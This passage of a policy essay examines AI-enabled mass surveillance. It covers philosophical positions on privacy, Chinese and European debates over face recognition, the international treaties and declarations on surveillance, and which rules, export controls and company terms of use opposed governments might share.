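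Others start from the individual's right to privacy. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended a "right to be let alone" in 1890, when portable cameras and gossip newspapers were new. People need somewhere to try out opinions and make mistakes without an audience. But each passer-by usually loses very little to cameras, whereas a robbery victim loses a great deal. If courts weigh one passer-by against one victim, they will nearly always decide against privacy, even if the whole network is dangerous.

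Confucian thought understands people through their relationships, as parents, children, neighbours and subjects, and values harmony among them. That fits a government that looks after people like a good parent much better than it fits a claim to be let alone. But Confucius himself is harder to cite in support of police surveillance. In the *Analects*, he says that people governed by punishments learn to avoid punishment without learning shame, and he disagrees with a governor who praises a man for testifying against his own father over a stolen sheep. Shang Yang, the ancient Chinese minister who made households watch and denounce one another, belonged to the rival Legalist school.

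People outside China make communal arguments too. The American sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Limits of Privacy* (1999) that privacy should sometimes give way to public safety and health. All such arguments raise the problem of who speaks for the community, and a government that punishes dissent makes it hard to find out what the community wants.

The last position holds that an unchecked power to watch is wrong even if nobody uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. By the same reasoning, a database of everyone's movements leaves people dependent on the goodwill of whoever controls it, even if it has so far been used only to catch thieves.

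One objection is that every state has powers it could abuse, including command of an army and access to tax records, and few people want to abolish those. Pettit would answer that such powers need effective checks. His argument therefore allows mass surveillance if the checks work. Whether they work is a question of fact, and it is hard to answer when the searches are secret.

### Lao Dongyan and the European police

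Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has repeatedly made the argument against unchecked power, which is some evidence that views on surveillance do not simply follow civilisations. In October 2019 she published an essay on WeChat against plans for face recognition in the Beijing subway. The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) reports that she doubted the authorities could protect the data, and complained that they had not consulted the public or been open about how the screening would work. She wrote that the pursuit of security had become "hysterical" and had produced suppression and panic.

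According to a summary by the Indian research centre CCAS, she also argued that the government controls any personal data a company holds. If so, China's rules on how companies may use facial data do not address the larger danger, which is the government's control of that data.

She objected in the residents' group chat when her housing compound decided to install face recognition, according to Shen's *Facial recognition data leaks rampant across China*. In January 2022 she wrote on the social network Weibo that the authorities did everything "in the name of security or social stability". The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS. In May censors deleted another of her posts, about surveillance under the zero-COVID policy. Two days later she called on China's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the risks and called for laws to limit such surveillance, FORUM-ASIA's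 *China* (2022) reports.

Many Chinese people share at least some of Lao's concerns, though a defender of the civilisational view could call her an exception and point to her research in Germany, the United States and Japan. China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan* does call her one of the lone voices on the subject. But in a survey of 6,100 people that Kostka and colleagues cite, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted an alternative to face recognition. A Beijing News poll of 1,515 residents found 87% against face recognition in commercial areas, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021). Most of this discontent concerns companies, which are safer to criticise than the police.

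Many people in Europe also want the police to have these tools. In a 2019 poll of 4,109 British adults, also cited by Kostka and colleagues, 49% supported police face recognition with appropriate safeguards. Ipsos' *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition* reports that in the same year only 24% of Germans and 23% of people in Britain wanted a total ban on government use. Hesse has since written live recognition into its police law.

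European support usually comes with conditions. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a British workshop in which most groups accepted live face recognition only for serious crime, not for minor offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted checks for bias in both the software and the watchlist. Lao, who wants the law to limit surveillance, might agree with much of this. The British participants could publish their conditions, and Ed Bridges could take his to the Court of Appeal. Lao had to make her case on a platform where censors could delete it.

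## What have governments already agreed about surveillance?

No treaty bans mass surveillance by name. The nearest thing to a worldwide ban is one sentence in the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. All 193 of UNESCO's member states at the time, including China, adopted the Recommendation, but it is not binding. The two main treaties that are binding date from the 1960s and use broader terms.

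Here is where three governments stand on the main texts:

| Text | Legal force | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on racial discrimination (1965) | Binding | Party | Party | Party |
| Covenant on civil and political rights (1966) | Binding | Signed, not ratified | Party | Party |
| UN resolution on digital privacy (2013) | Not binding | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
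| China's data-security initiative (2020) | Not binding | Author | Not joined | Not joined |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Not binding | Adopted | Not a member at the time | Adopted |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Binds states that ratify it | Not signed | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2024 |
| UN cybercrime convention (2024) | Binds states that ratify it | Signed in 2025 | Did not sign at the 2025 ceremony | Signed in 2025 |
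| Pall Mall code on spyware (2025) | Not binding | Not a supporter | Announced in 2025 that it would join | Co-founder |

### One sentence from UNESCO

Paragraph 26 of UNESCO's official text, under the heading of proportionality and doing no harm, ends with the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

The sentence on social scoring and mass surveillance was a late addition. A group of 24 independent experts began drafting in spring 2020 and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that September. The draft already had a paragraph 26 with tests for choosing an AI method, but it did not mention social scoring or mass surveillance. Forty-eight governments then sent written comments, UNESCO's staff revised the text, and government experts negotiated it from April to June 2021. The sentence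 appears in its final wording in UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which those experts approved on 25 June.

Other parts of the paragraph became stricter over the same nine months. The 2020 draft required a human to make the final decision only in matters of life and death. The 2021 text extends this to any decision whose effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, and adds that the use of AI must not violate human rights.

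Some accounts say that Germany and Italy proposed the words on social scoring and were aiming at China. Germany's part is plausible. In the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 18. Sitzung* (2022), the minutes of a committee meeting in the German parliament, Jeannine Hausmann of the German UNESCO Commission describes her government as very active and successful in the negotiations. Her description is evidence of Germany's general influence but doesn't show who proposed this wording, so the accounts remain unconfirmed.

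### How China could accept it

China may have accepted the Recommendation reluctantly. Lutz Möller, also of the German commission, told the same committee that China had tried at the last minute to stop it by every available means. The minutes give no reason, and Möller was speaking for a country that had opposed China's position. China may have disliked the text's overall emphasis on human rights but not minded the one sentence about surveillance much. It also could not veto the Recommendation, because a UNESCO recommendation needs only a majority.

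The sentence was also easy for governments to accept, because the Recommendation defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, and the word "purposes" can be read narrowly. A government can say that the purpose of its cameras is to catch thieves, and that scanning everyone who walks past is only the method. Paragraph 11 also allows states to limit human rights if the limits are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, which is much how Chinese officials would describe their camera network.

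China could agree to the pledge on social scoring without changing anything, because Beijing had already stopped cities from using points to punish residents. Brussee observes that the pledge must have puzzled people who believed China had a national citizen score.

No one enforces the Recommendation. Members must report on their progress every four years, but they don't have to turn the text into national law. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) shows that this lack of legal force helped settle the main disputes over the draft. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. Most other governments refused, arguing in part that the text was non-binding and that everyone understood each country's laws would be respected anyway. Governments also agreed that UNESCO would help only "interested" states assess how ready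 they were to apply the Recommendation.

UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the sentence as an explicit ban, but "should not" is advice. In the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos calls these uses of AI invasive without naming any country. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) notes that some of the states that adopted the text were known to use such technology against minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials acknowledged only that there had been "difficult conversations".

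Vague wording also suited some democracies, because a precise definition of mass surveillance would have caused trouble for Britain as well as China. The sentence has no exception for the police or national security. Read literally, it would forbid British vans from scanning a high street. It would also forbid using AI to search data from bulk interception, which the European Court of Human Rights allows with safeguards. Britain adopted the sentence and has since bought more vans. During the negotiations, Britain and Singapore said they would have preferred the Universal Declaration of Human Rights' wording on privacy, which protects people only from "arbitrary" interference.

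The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018 for reasons unrelated to AI and was still outside it in 2021. American and Israeli officials attended the negotiations as observers, and Hausmann said that neither country was unhappy with the result. The United States rejoined in July 2023, bringing the membership to 194. Two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. Its departure will change little in law, but it will no longer have to report on how it applies the Recommendation. Before that announcement, analysts quoted in The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025) already thought the text was far from being a universal framework that governments could act on.

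### What the human rights treaties require

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966, is the main binding treaty on privacy. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. More than 170 states are parties, including the United States, Britain, India, Russia and every member of the European Union.

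The covenant bans both unlawful and arbitrary interference with privacy. An interference is unlawful if domestic law does not allow it. Even a lawful interference can be arbitrary, because the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, has held since 1988 that interference must also be reasonable in the circumstances. A parliament therefore could not meet the requirement simply by passing a law that let the police keep records of everyone's movements for ever. The committee also wants a designated authority to decide on each interference individually, which is easy to apply to a phone tap but very hard to apply to a camera that scans a whole crowd.

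Article 17 has no permanent exclusion for national security. A state can suspend it during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must notify the other parties.

The covenant has two large gaps. The first concerns foreigners. Each state must protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads this to mean that it owes nothing under the treaty to people abroad. On that reading, American agencies may collect the emails of everyone in Brazil without violating Article 17. The Human Rights Committee disagrees, and in 2014 it told the United States that its surveillance must be lawful, necessary and proportionate wherever the targets live. The second gap concerns enforcement. The committee's views are not binding, and it can hear complaints from individuals only against states that have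 accepted that procedure, which neither the United States nor Britain has done.

The other gap is China, which signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. It must avoid defeating the covenant's purpose, but it does not have to obey Article 17. The covenant does bind Hong Kong, because Britain extended it to the city while it ruled there and the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, keeps it in force. So a Hong Kong resident whom the SmartView cameras identify has a right under Article 17 that a resident of Shenzhen, just across the boundary, does not have.

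China is bound by the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, which it joined in 1981 and which has 182 parties. The convention covers any distinction based on race, descent or ethnic origin that has the purpose or the effect of impairing people's rights, and it has no exception for national security. China describes its police data platform in Xinjiang as a tool against terrorism, but because the convention also covers effects, that purpose is no defence if the people the platform lists are overwhelmingly Uyghurs without good reason.

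In 2018 the committee that monitors this convention expressed alarm at reports of mass detention in Xinjiang and of mass surveillance that disproportionately affected Uyghurs. China rejected the criticism. Other governments cannot take the dispute to the International Court of Justice under the convention, because when China joined, it refused to accept the clause that allows this.

The convention forbids discrimination but not surveillance itself, so it would be hard to show a breach if a government watched all its citizens equally closely. It is still the strongest legal commitment on the subject that China shares with Europe and the United States.

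### Surveillance of whom?

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, most governments that complained about mass surveillance were objecting to foreign spying. The US National Security Agency had reportedly monitored the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the phone of Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel. Brazil and Germany proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on "the right to privacy in the digital age", which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2013.

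An early draft referred to human rights violations that might result from surveillance, including surveillance across borders. The United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners objected, and the final text expresses concern about the "negative impact" of surveillance on human rights, especially when states carry it out on a mass scale. The text also accepts that public security may justify collecting some sensitive information, as long as states comply with human rights law.

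The Assembly has returned to the subject about every two years. By 2022 it was asking states to ensure that face recognition does not enable arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, including of peaceful protesters. This request applies more directly to domestic policing than anything in the 2013 text, and China did not call for a vote. But the words "arbitrary or unlawful" come from the covenant, and a government that considers its own policing lawful and reasonable can agree to them without conceding anything.

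China proposed its own text, the Global Initiative on Data Security, in September 2020. It asks states to oppose "mass surveillance against other States" and the unauthorised collection of their people's personal information. It also says that companies should not build secret back doors into their products, and that states should not obtain data stored in another country without permission. The initiative was partly a response to the American government, which was urging its allies to remove Chinese companies from their telephone networks, arguing that Beijing could use them to spy. The Arab League endorsed the same principles in a joint text with China in 2021, and five Central Asian states did so in 2022.

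The initiative does not restrict what a government does to its own people. An American agency that collected the emails of everyone in Kazakhstan would breach the principles, but police in Xinjiang who read every message sent in the region would not. By contrast, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon protected only Americans.

Chinese, German and American officials can therefore all condemn mass surveillance while objecting to different things. UNESCO's sentence covers both kinds because it does not specify who is surveilling whom. That probably made it easier to adopt, since each government could assume it referred to somebody else.

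### Newer treaties and what they leave out

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Japan and Canada followed in 2025. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members. By mid-2025, no one had ratified it.

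The preamble opposes using AI for "repressive purposes", including through arbitrary or unlawful surveillance. The articles that follow are more general, and require governments to protect privacy, assess risks and give people a way to complain. Governments must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI, but they can decide against it.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. Activities excluded for national security must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. But this condition adds little, because states already have to obey the human rights treaties they have joined, and the convention gives no outside body the power to check what an intelligence agency does. An American agency that bought location data for counter-terrorism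 could remain outside the convention. The convention does cover ordinary policing, so Britain would find it harder to exclude its vans.

The Pall Mall Process deals with a narrower problem, the trade in commercial hacking tools such as Pegasus. Britain and France started it in London in February 2024, and more than twenty governments backed a voluntary code of practice in Paris in April 2025. They promise to use such tools lawfully, supervise their own agencies, control exports and help victims. The code treats spyware as legitimate for fighting serious crime and protecting national security, and governments that back it do not promise to stop buying spyware.

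Neither China nor Israel, where Pegasus's maker is based, was among the supporters. The code also covers only tools that companies sell, so it does not restrict an agency that writes its own. Because it concerns breaking into particular devices, a supporter could comply and still run face recognition on every street.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime gives investigators more power. Russia started the process in 2019, over Western objections, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. In October 2025, 71 states and the EU signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi. China, Russia and Britain were among them, but the United States was not. The treaty remains open for signature until 31 December 2026 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

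Each party must give its authorities the power to preserve electronic data, to record in real time who is communicating with whom, and to intercept the content of messages in serious cases. Parties must also help one another collect electronic evidence, a duty that extends beyond hacking to any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Suppose a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, and one of its critics has an email account with a company abroad. The government could ask the company's home state for the messages. The treaty lets that state refuse if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, and it also says that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights. These safeguards matter when the request goes to a country with independent courts, but they are of little use to the critic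 if the two governments are friends, because refusal is optional.

The treaty does not authorise mass surveillance, because its interception powers apply to specified communications. But it risks spreading the equipment and habits of interception to countries with weak courts. Supporters reasonably reply that fraud and child abuse cross borders, and that the evidence is often on a server in another country.

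### AI summits and the UN dialogue

Governments have said less about surveillance when AI was the main subject. At the first AI safety summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It focuses on the dangers of the most capable models and mentions privacy and data protection, but not surveillance. The Seoul Declaration of 2024 and the Paris statement of 2025 do not mention surveillance either. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, ORF Middle East reports, but their reasons were unrelated to surveillance. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has seven themes, including access to AI, science and skills, but surveillance is not one of them.

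In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States proposed and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. That could cover a system like the police surveillance platform in Xinjiang, but the resolution gives no examples, leaves out military uses and is not binding.

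In the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted that September, governments commit to making sure that their laws on surveillance and encryption comply with international law. During the negotiations China proposed a long list of amendments, and Devex reported that the diplomats in charge left many of them out of a draft. The commitment holds each government only to the international law that binds it, which for China does not include Article 17.

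The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is the newest forum. The resolution that created it lists human rights, transparency and human oversight among the topics for discussion, but not surveillance, and it excludes military uses of AI. Any government can raise surveillance there, but the Dialogue cannot make rules.

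## Which rules on surveillance could opposed governments share?

Amodei is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he makes an exception for biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". A virus released in one country could spread to another and kill its ruler, so even governments that distrust each other share a reason to stop anyone from making one. Surveillance does not give them the same shared reason, because rulers can gain from watching their own citizens and the people harmed by it are not the ones who negotiate treaties.

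A shared fear of a weapon has not always been enough to make governments obey a ban on it. Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax from one of its military plants killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. A rule on domestic surveillance would be at least as hard to check, and governments would have less to gain by keeping it.

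### Agreeing without the same reasons

Governments that disagree about freedom and order might still agree on a rule. One way is what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same basic laws for reasons drawn from their own religions or philosophies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which defended religious freedom on Catholic grounds in 1965. An atheist could defend the same freedom for secular reasons.

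In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) contrasted such a consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power does. He warned that an agreement based only on interests depends on lucky circumstances. But he was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who want fair terms with one another and will give something up to keep them. Washington and Beijing probably do not see each other that way.

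ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, nevertheless apply the idea to AI. They point to human rights, which Buddhists and Western philosophers can both support although they disagree about the importance of the individual. Critics fear that the shared rules will be too "thin" to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications is harder to undermine, but concede that the worry is fair if the parties sign for reasons that have little to do with ethics.

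In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1994) describes how people can agree on particular cases without agreeing on a theory behind them. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. One person may want to protect a rare plant for nature's sake and another because it might yield a medicine, but both can vote for the same law. People can also accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without having a theory of punishment.

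He observes that people also agree on principles without settling what those principles mean. Everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. UNESCO's statement against mass surveillance is this kind of agreement, but the speed limit is a better model for surveillance rules. Officials in Brussels and Beijing don't need the same idea of privacy to agree that a shop must delete a customer's facial data within a day. But unlike a speeding motorist, a government that breaks a surveillance rule usually can't be brought before a judge.

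### Do empty promises help?

Vague agreements can do harm. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied government repression from 1976 to 1999 and found that states often ratified human rights treaties for appearance's sake. Some became more repressive afterwards, perhaps because ratification made them look respectable and eased the pressure on them. Guatemala had ratified all six main treaties by 1992, and its abuses reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. A government could use a pledge against mass surveillance in the same way, citing it to deflect complaints about its cameras.

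The same study found that campaigners could use these promises to improve how governments behaved. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely to win recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then cited its human rights clauses against their own governments, and the West took up their cases.

*The Changing Standard of Accountability* disputes the more pessimistic finding. Monitoring groups have become stricter, so the same conduct now gets a worse report. After correcting for this, the paper finds that ratification is associated with more respect for human rights. This doesn't prove that treaties improve conduct, because governments that already intend to behave better may be more willing to sign.

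A government's promises on surveillance are most useful to critics who are free to quote them in public. In a country where censors delete posts like Lao Dongyan's, most of the pressure has to come from outside, and outsiders need the promises worded precisely enough to show that the government has broken them.

### Three tests

A rule has a realistic chance between opposed governments if it passes three tests:

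1. Acceptance: does it match what both sides already accept in their laws or stated policies?
2. Power: can a government keep it without giving up power it regards as vital?
3. Checking: can outsiders find out whether a government is keeping it?

These tests measure only whether a rule is feasible. A ban on something nobody wants to do would easily pass the first two without changing what anyone does, so whether a rule is worth having also depends on what it would change.

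### Scores, shops and police software

A ban on all-purpose citizen scores that carry penalties would be the easiest rule to agree on. The EU has one, and China's central government has told cities not to punish residents with scores. Further instructions from December 2020, summarised by China Justice Observer, required officials to define the scope of credit information accurately to prevent abuse. Neither side would have to give up anything it relies on. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, since residents would almost certainly hear about it if a city cut people's benefits over a score.

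For the same reasons, the ban would change little. Its main effect would be to make it more embarrassing for a government to revive the idea. It would not cover China's court blacklist, and a ban broad enough to do so might also threaten the American no-fly list. The narrower ban would also miss a secret score that police used to decide whom to visit. Beijing's restraint also rests on policy documents that it can rewrite.

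Limits on how companies collect faces also have support on both sides. China's 2025 measures and EU privacy law both require companies to have a specific purpose for collecting them. Chinese regulators were already acting against careless companies before 2025. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that the Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps in 2019 and banned 100 that November for violating data-privacy standards. The laws need not be identical to achieve similar results, which the Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) calls "functional equivalence" between institutions. Customers can see whether a shop lets them enter without a face scan, and researchers can test where an app sends its data.

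The United States would be harder to persuade than China. It has no federal law of this kind, though Illinois has let people sue over their biometric data since 2008. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. American agencies also buy searches from Clearview AI, and a strict rule would outlaw that company's database. Chinese police would lose much less because they have their own databases.

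Police forces might also accept common standards for accuracy, security and record-keeping. Few want to waste time on the wrong person or see their files sold. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what was said to be a Shanghai police database covering a billion people, so China has good reason to care about security. Chinese companies, including SenseTime and Hikvision, have submitted their software to the same American government tests as Western companies, which shows that the two sides can measure accuracy the same way.

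However, more accurate face recognition helps the police find protesters as well as robbers. Requiring police to log their searches would do more to protect the people they search for. Nikolay Glukhin, the Moscow metro protester, could not prove that police had used face recognition on him. A log would have shown whether they had, if a judge independent of the police could have read it. Outsiders can test a product in a laboratory, but the police who use it choose the match threshold and the watchlist.

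The choice of forum would matter too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were drafting face-recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many poorer countries adopt. Standards written by the equipment's sellers may describe what the equipment can do rather than limit how police use it.

### Minorities, foreigners and Amodei's taboo

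A rule against singling out ethnic or religious groups would restate what the racial discrimination convention requires of China, the United States and Europe, and extend it to religion. China's constitution also forbids discrimination against any ethnic group. The practice has embarrassed Chinese companies, too. In 2020 the research firm IPVM revealed that Alibaba's cloud business had developed software that could pick out Uyghur faces. Alibaba said it was dismayed and would not let anyone use its technology against particular ethnic groups.

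Shared rules are difficult to agree on because they would limit governments' power. Beijing regards control of Xinjiang as vital, and it rejected the UN's findings there outright. Democracies have also monitored minorities. After the attacks of September 2001, the New York police set up a unit to map Muslim neighbourhoods, mosques and cafés. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the unit's work had produced no leads for a terrorism investigation in six years, and the force closed it in 2014.

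How easily inspectors can check a rule depends on how governments write it. A ban on software that labels faces by ethnicity would be fairly easy to check, because that function tends to appear in manuals, tenders and product tests. But the Xinjiang platform could list people for avoiding the front door without using the word "Uyghur". To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply to the software's effects, and inspectors would need to compare the ethnic makeup of the police lists with that of the population. Governments could agree on the narrow ban much sooner, but it would miss much of what police in Xinjiang have done.

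A ban on mass surveillance of foreign populations comes closest to the biological case, since any ruler may be a victim of foreign spies. Brazil and Germany complained about American spying in 2013, and China proposed such a rule in 2020. According to DigiChina, a Stanford project that studies Chinese technology policy, China's proposal contains little detail, and Beijing added more as it won partners.

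The ban fails the other two tests badly. The Internet Governance Project notes that China and the United States mostly ignore the norm against collecting foreigners' data. Both consider foreign intelligence essential, and they hide it so well that the public usually learns of an operation only from a leak or a discovered hack. Amodei's position shows how hard it would be to win support for the ban. He rejects mass surveillance at home but wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

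Opposed governments might be able to agree on a narrower rule. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The deal left ordinary spying alone, which is probably why they could agree. The security firm FireEye then found far fewer Chinese intrusions, though the decline had begun about a year before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

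Amodei's proposed taboo is the most ambitious of the six. He wants democracies to restrict themselves first, then use that precedent to build an international norm against the worst uses of powerful AI. He argues that large-scale surveillance with such systems should in some cases count as a crime against humanity, because it amounts to an attempt to take away people's freedom permanently.

Governments may find it easier to renounce the surveillance he describes because they have not built it yet. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and both China and the United States have joined that ban. A taboo could also deter individual officials, who might worry about arrest abroad even if their own government never signed a ban.

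But existing law doesn't fit the proposal well. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists acts that are crimes against humanity when committed in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The list includes murder, torture and persecution, but not surveillance. Surveillance could help to prove persecution, which means severely depriving a group of its fundamental rights, but under the statute persecution must be linked to another listed act or to another crime within the court's jurisdiction. China, the United States, Russia and India are not members of the court. In 2020 the prosecutor declined to open an investigation into Xinjiang because the alleged crimes there had taken place in a non-member's territory. Governments plan to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity at the UN in 2028 and 2029, and could raise Amodei's idea there.

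Amodei also makes the taboo harder for Beijing to accept by mentioning a stronger version of his argument, that nobody could accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese diplomat who read that passage would reasonably conclude that the taboo was aimed at the Communist Party itself.

| Rule | Both sides accept it? | Leaves vital power alone? | Outsiders can check? | What it would change |
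|---|---|---|---|---|
| No all-purpose citizen score with penalties | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Little now, but it would discourage a revival |
| Limits on companies' collection of faces | EU and China, but no US federal law | Mostly | Yes | Protects people from companies, not the police |
| Standards for police systems | Mostly | Yes, if records stay internal | Products, but not their use | Fewer wrongful stops, more efficient police |
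| No singling out of ethnic or religious groups | In words | No, in Xinjiang | In part | A great deal |
| No mass surveillance of foreign populations | In words | No | Rarely | A great deal |
| Worst uses as crimes against humanity | No | No | In part | The most, if rulers feared prosecution |

The rules that would protect people most are the least likely to win agreement. Governments may have the best chance of progress if they negotiate a small, checkable part of a difficult rule, such as the ban on ethnicity labels.

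### Export controls

Some rules work without universal consent, because the countries that sell equipment can refuse to supply it. The United States put 28 Chinese organisations, including 20 police bodies and the camera maker Hikvision, on an export restriction list in October 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang. Hikvision's revenue still rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, helped by a huge home market. The Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, which depended more on foreign money and customers, had trouble with its debts soon after the United States added it to the same list in 2021.

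Amodei wants to go much further and ban all sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China. He thinks chips are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and that China is several years behind in mass-producing the best ones.

Chip controls would do less to limit simpler surveillance. Suppose a billion people each send 100 short messages a day, and a small language model with 8 billion parameters processes them all. At 30 tokens (word fragments) a message, that makes three trillion tokens a day. Each token takes about 16 billion calculations, and a leading chip from 2023 can do perhaps 400 trillion a second in practice, so about 1,400 chips would be enough. China has many times that number. The controls would matter more for the system Amodei fears, in which millions of copies of a far better model reason about each citizen's loyalty.

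Critics object that such controls serve rivalry more than human rights. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is suicidal and only cooperation can work. Restrictions also provoke the countries they target. NDTV's *China unveils global data security initiative* reports that China announced the initiative a month after the American government moved against "untrusted" Chinese apps, and complained that some countries were "bullying" others.

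This objection is stronger against controls on a whole country than against controls on particular conduct. Since 2021, EU law has let governments require a licence to export surveillance technology that the buyer might use for internal repression, whatever country the buyer is in. A rule based on conduct is easier to defend as a principle, but this law covers only equipment designed for covert surveillance, so it may not apply to an ordinary street camera.

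### Purchasing conditions and company terms

Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. These can take effect quickly, but the next government can drop them as fast. A 2018 American law stopped federal agencies from buying Hikvision cameras. Its main motive was fear of Chinese spying, so it did little to limit how American police use cameras from other companies. In March 2023 President Biden barred agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk or that foreign governments had used for repression. The following year the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with the spyware company Paragon. The White House paused the contract for review, and the Trump administration lifted the pause in 2025.

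AI companies' terms of use apply even to customers whom no treaty binds. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help planning a system to track the movements of Uyghurs. But a banned customer can often switch to another model. Earlier that year OpenAI had banned accounts connected with a tool for monitoring protests, and its investigators thought the tool itself ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

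Companies also change their policies. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite that decision as proof that such campaigns can work. Google then promised not to build surveillance tools that violated international norms, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

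Even a company that follows its own terms may help with work it would not do directly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic supplied Claude through Palantir, whose software ICE uses to track down migrants. This did not clearly break Amodei's red lines, but The Decoder argues that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

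One objection in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was that private firms should not overrule elected governments. The objection is weaker when the people under surveillance cannot vote for the government watching them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, in breach of terms that forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Most of the Palestinians on those recordings cannot vote in Israeli elections. Microsoft acted only after the *Guardian* revealed what the unit was storing, and the newspaper reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings elsewhere.
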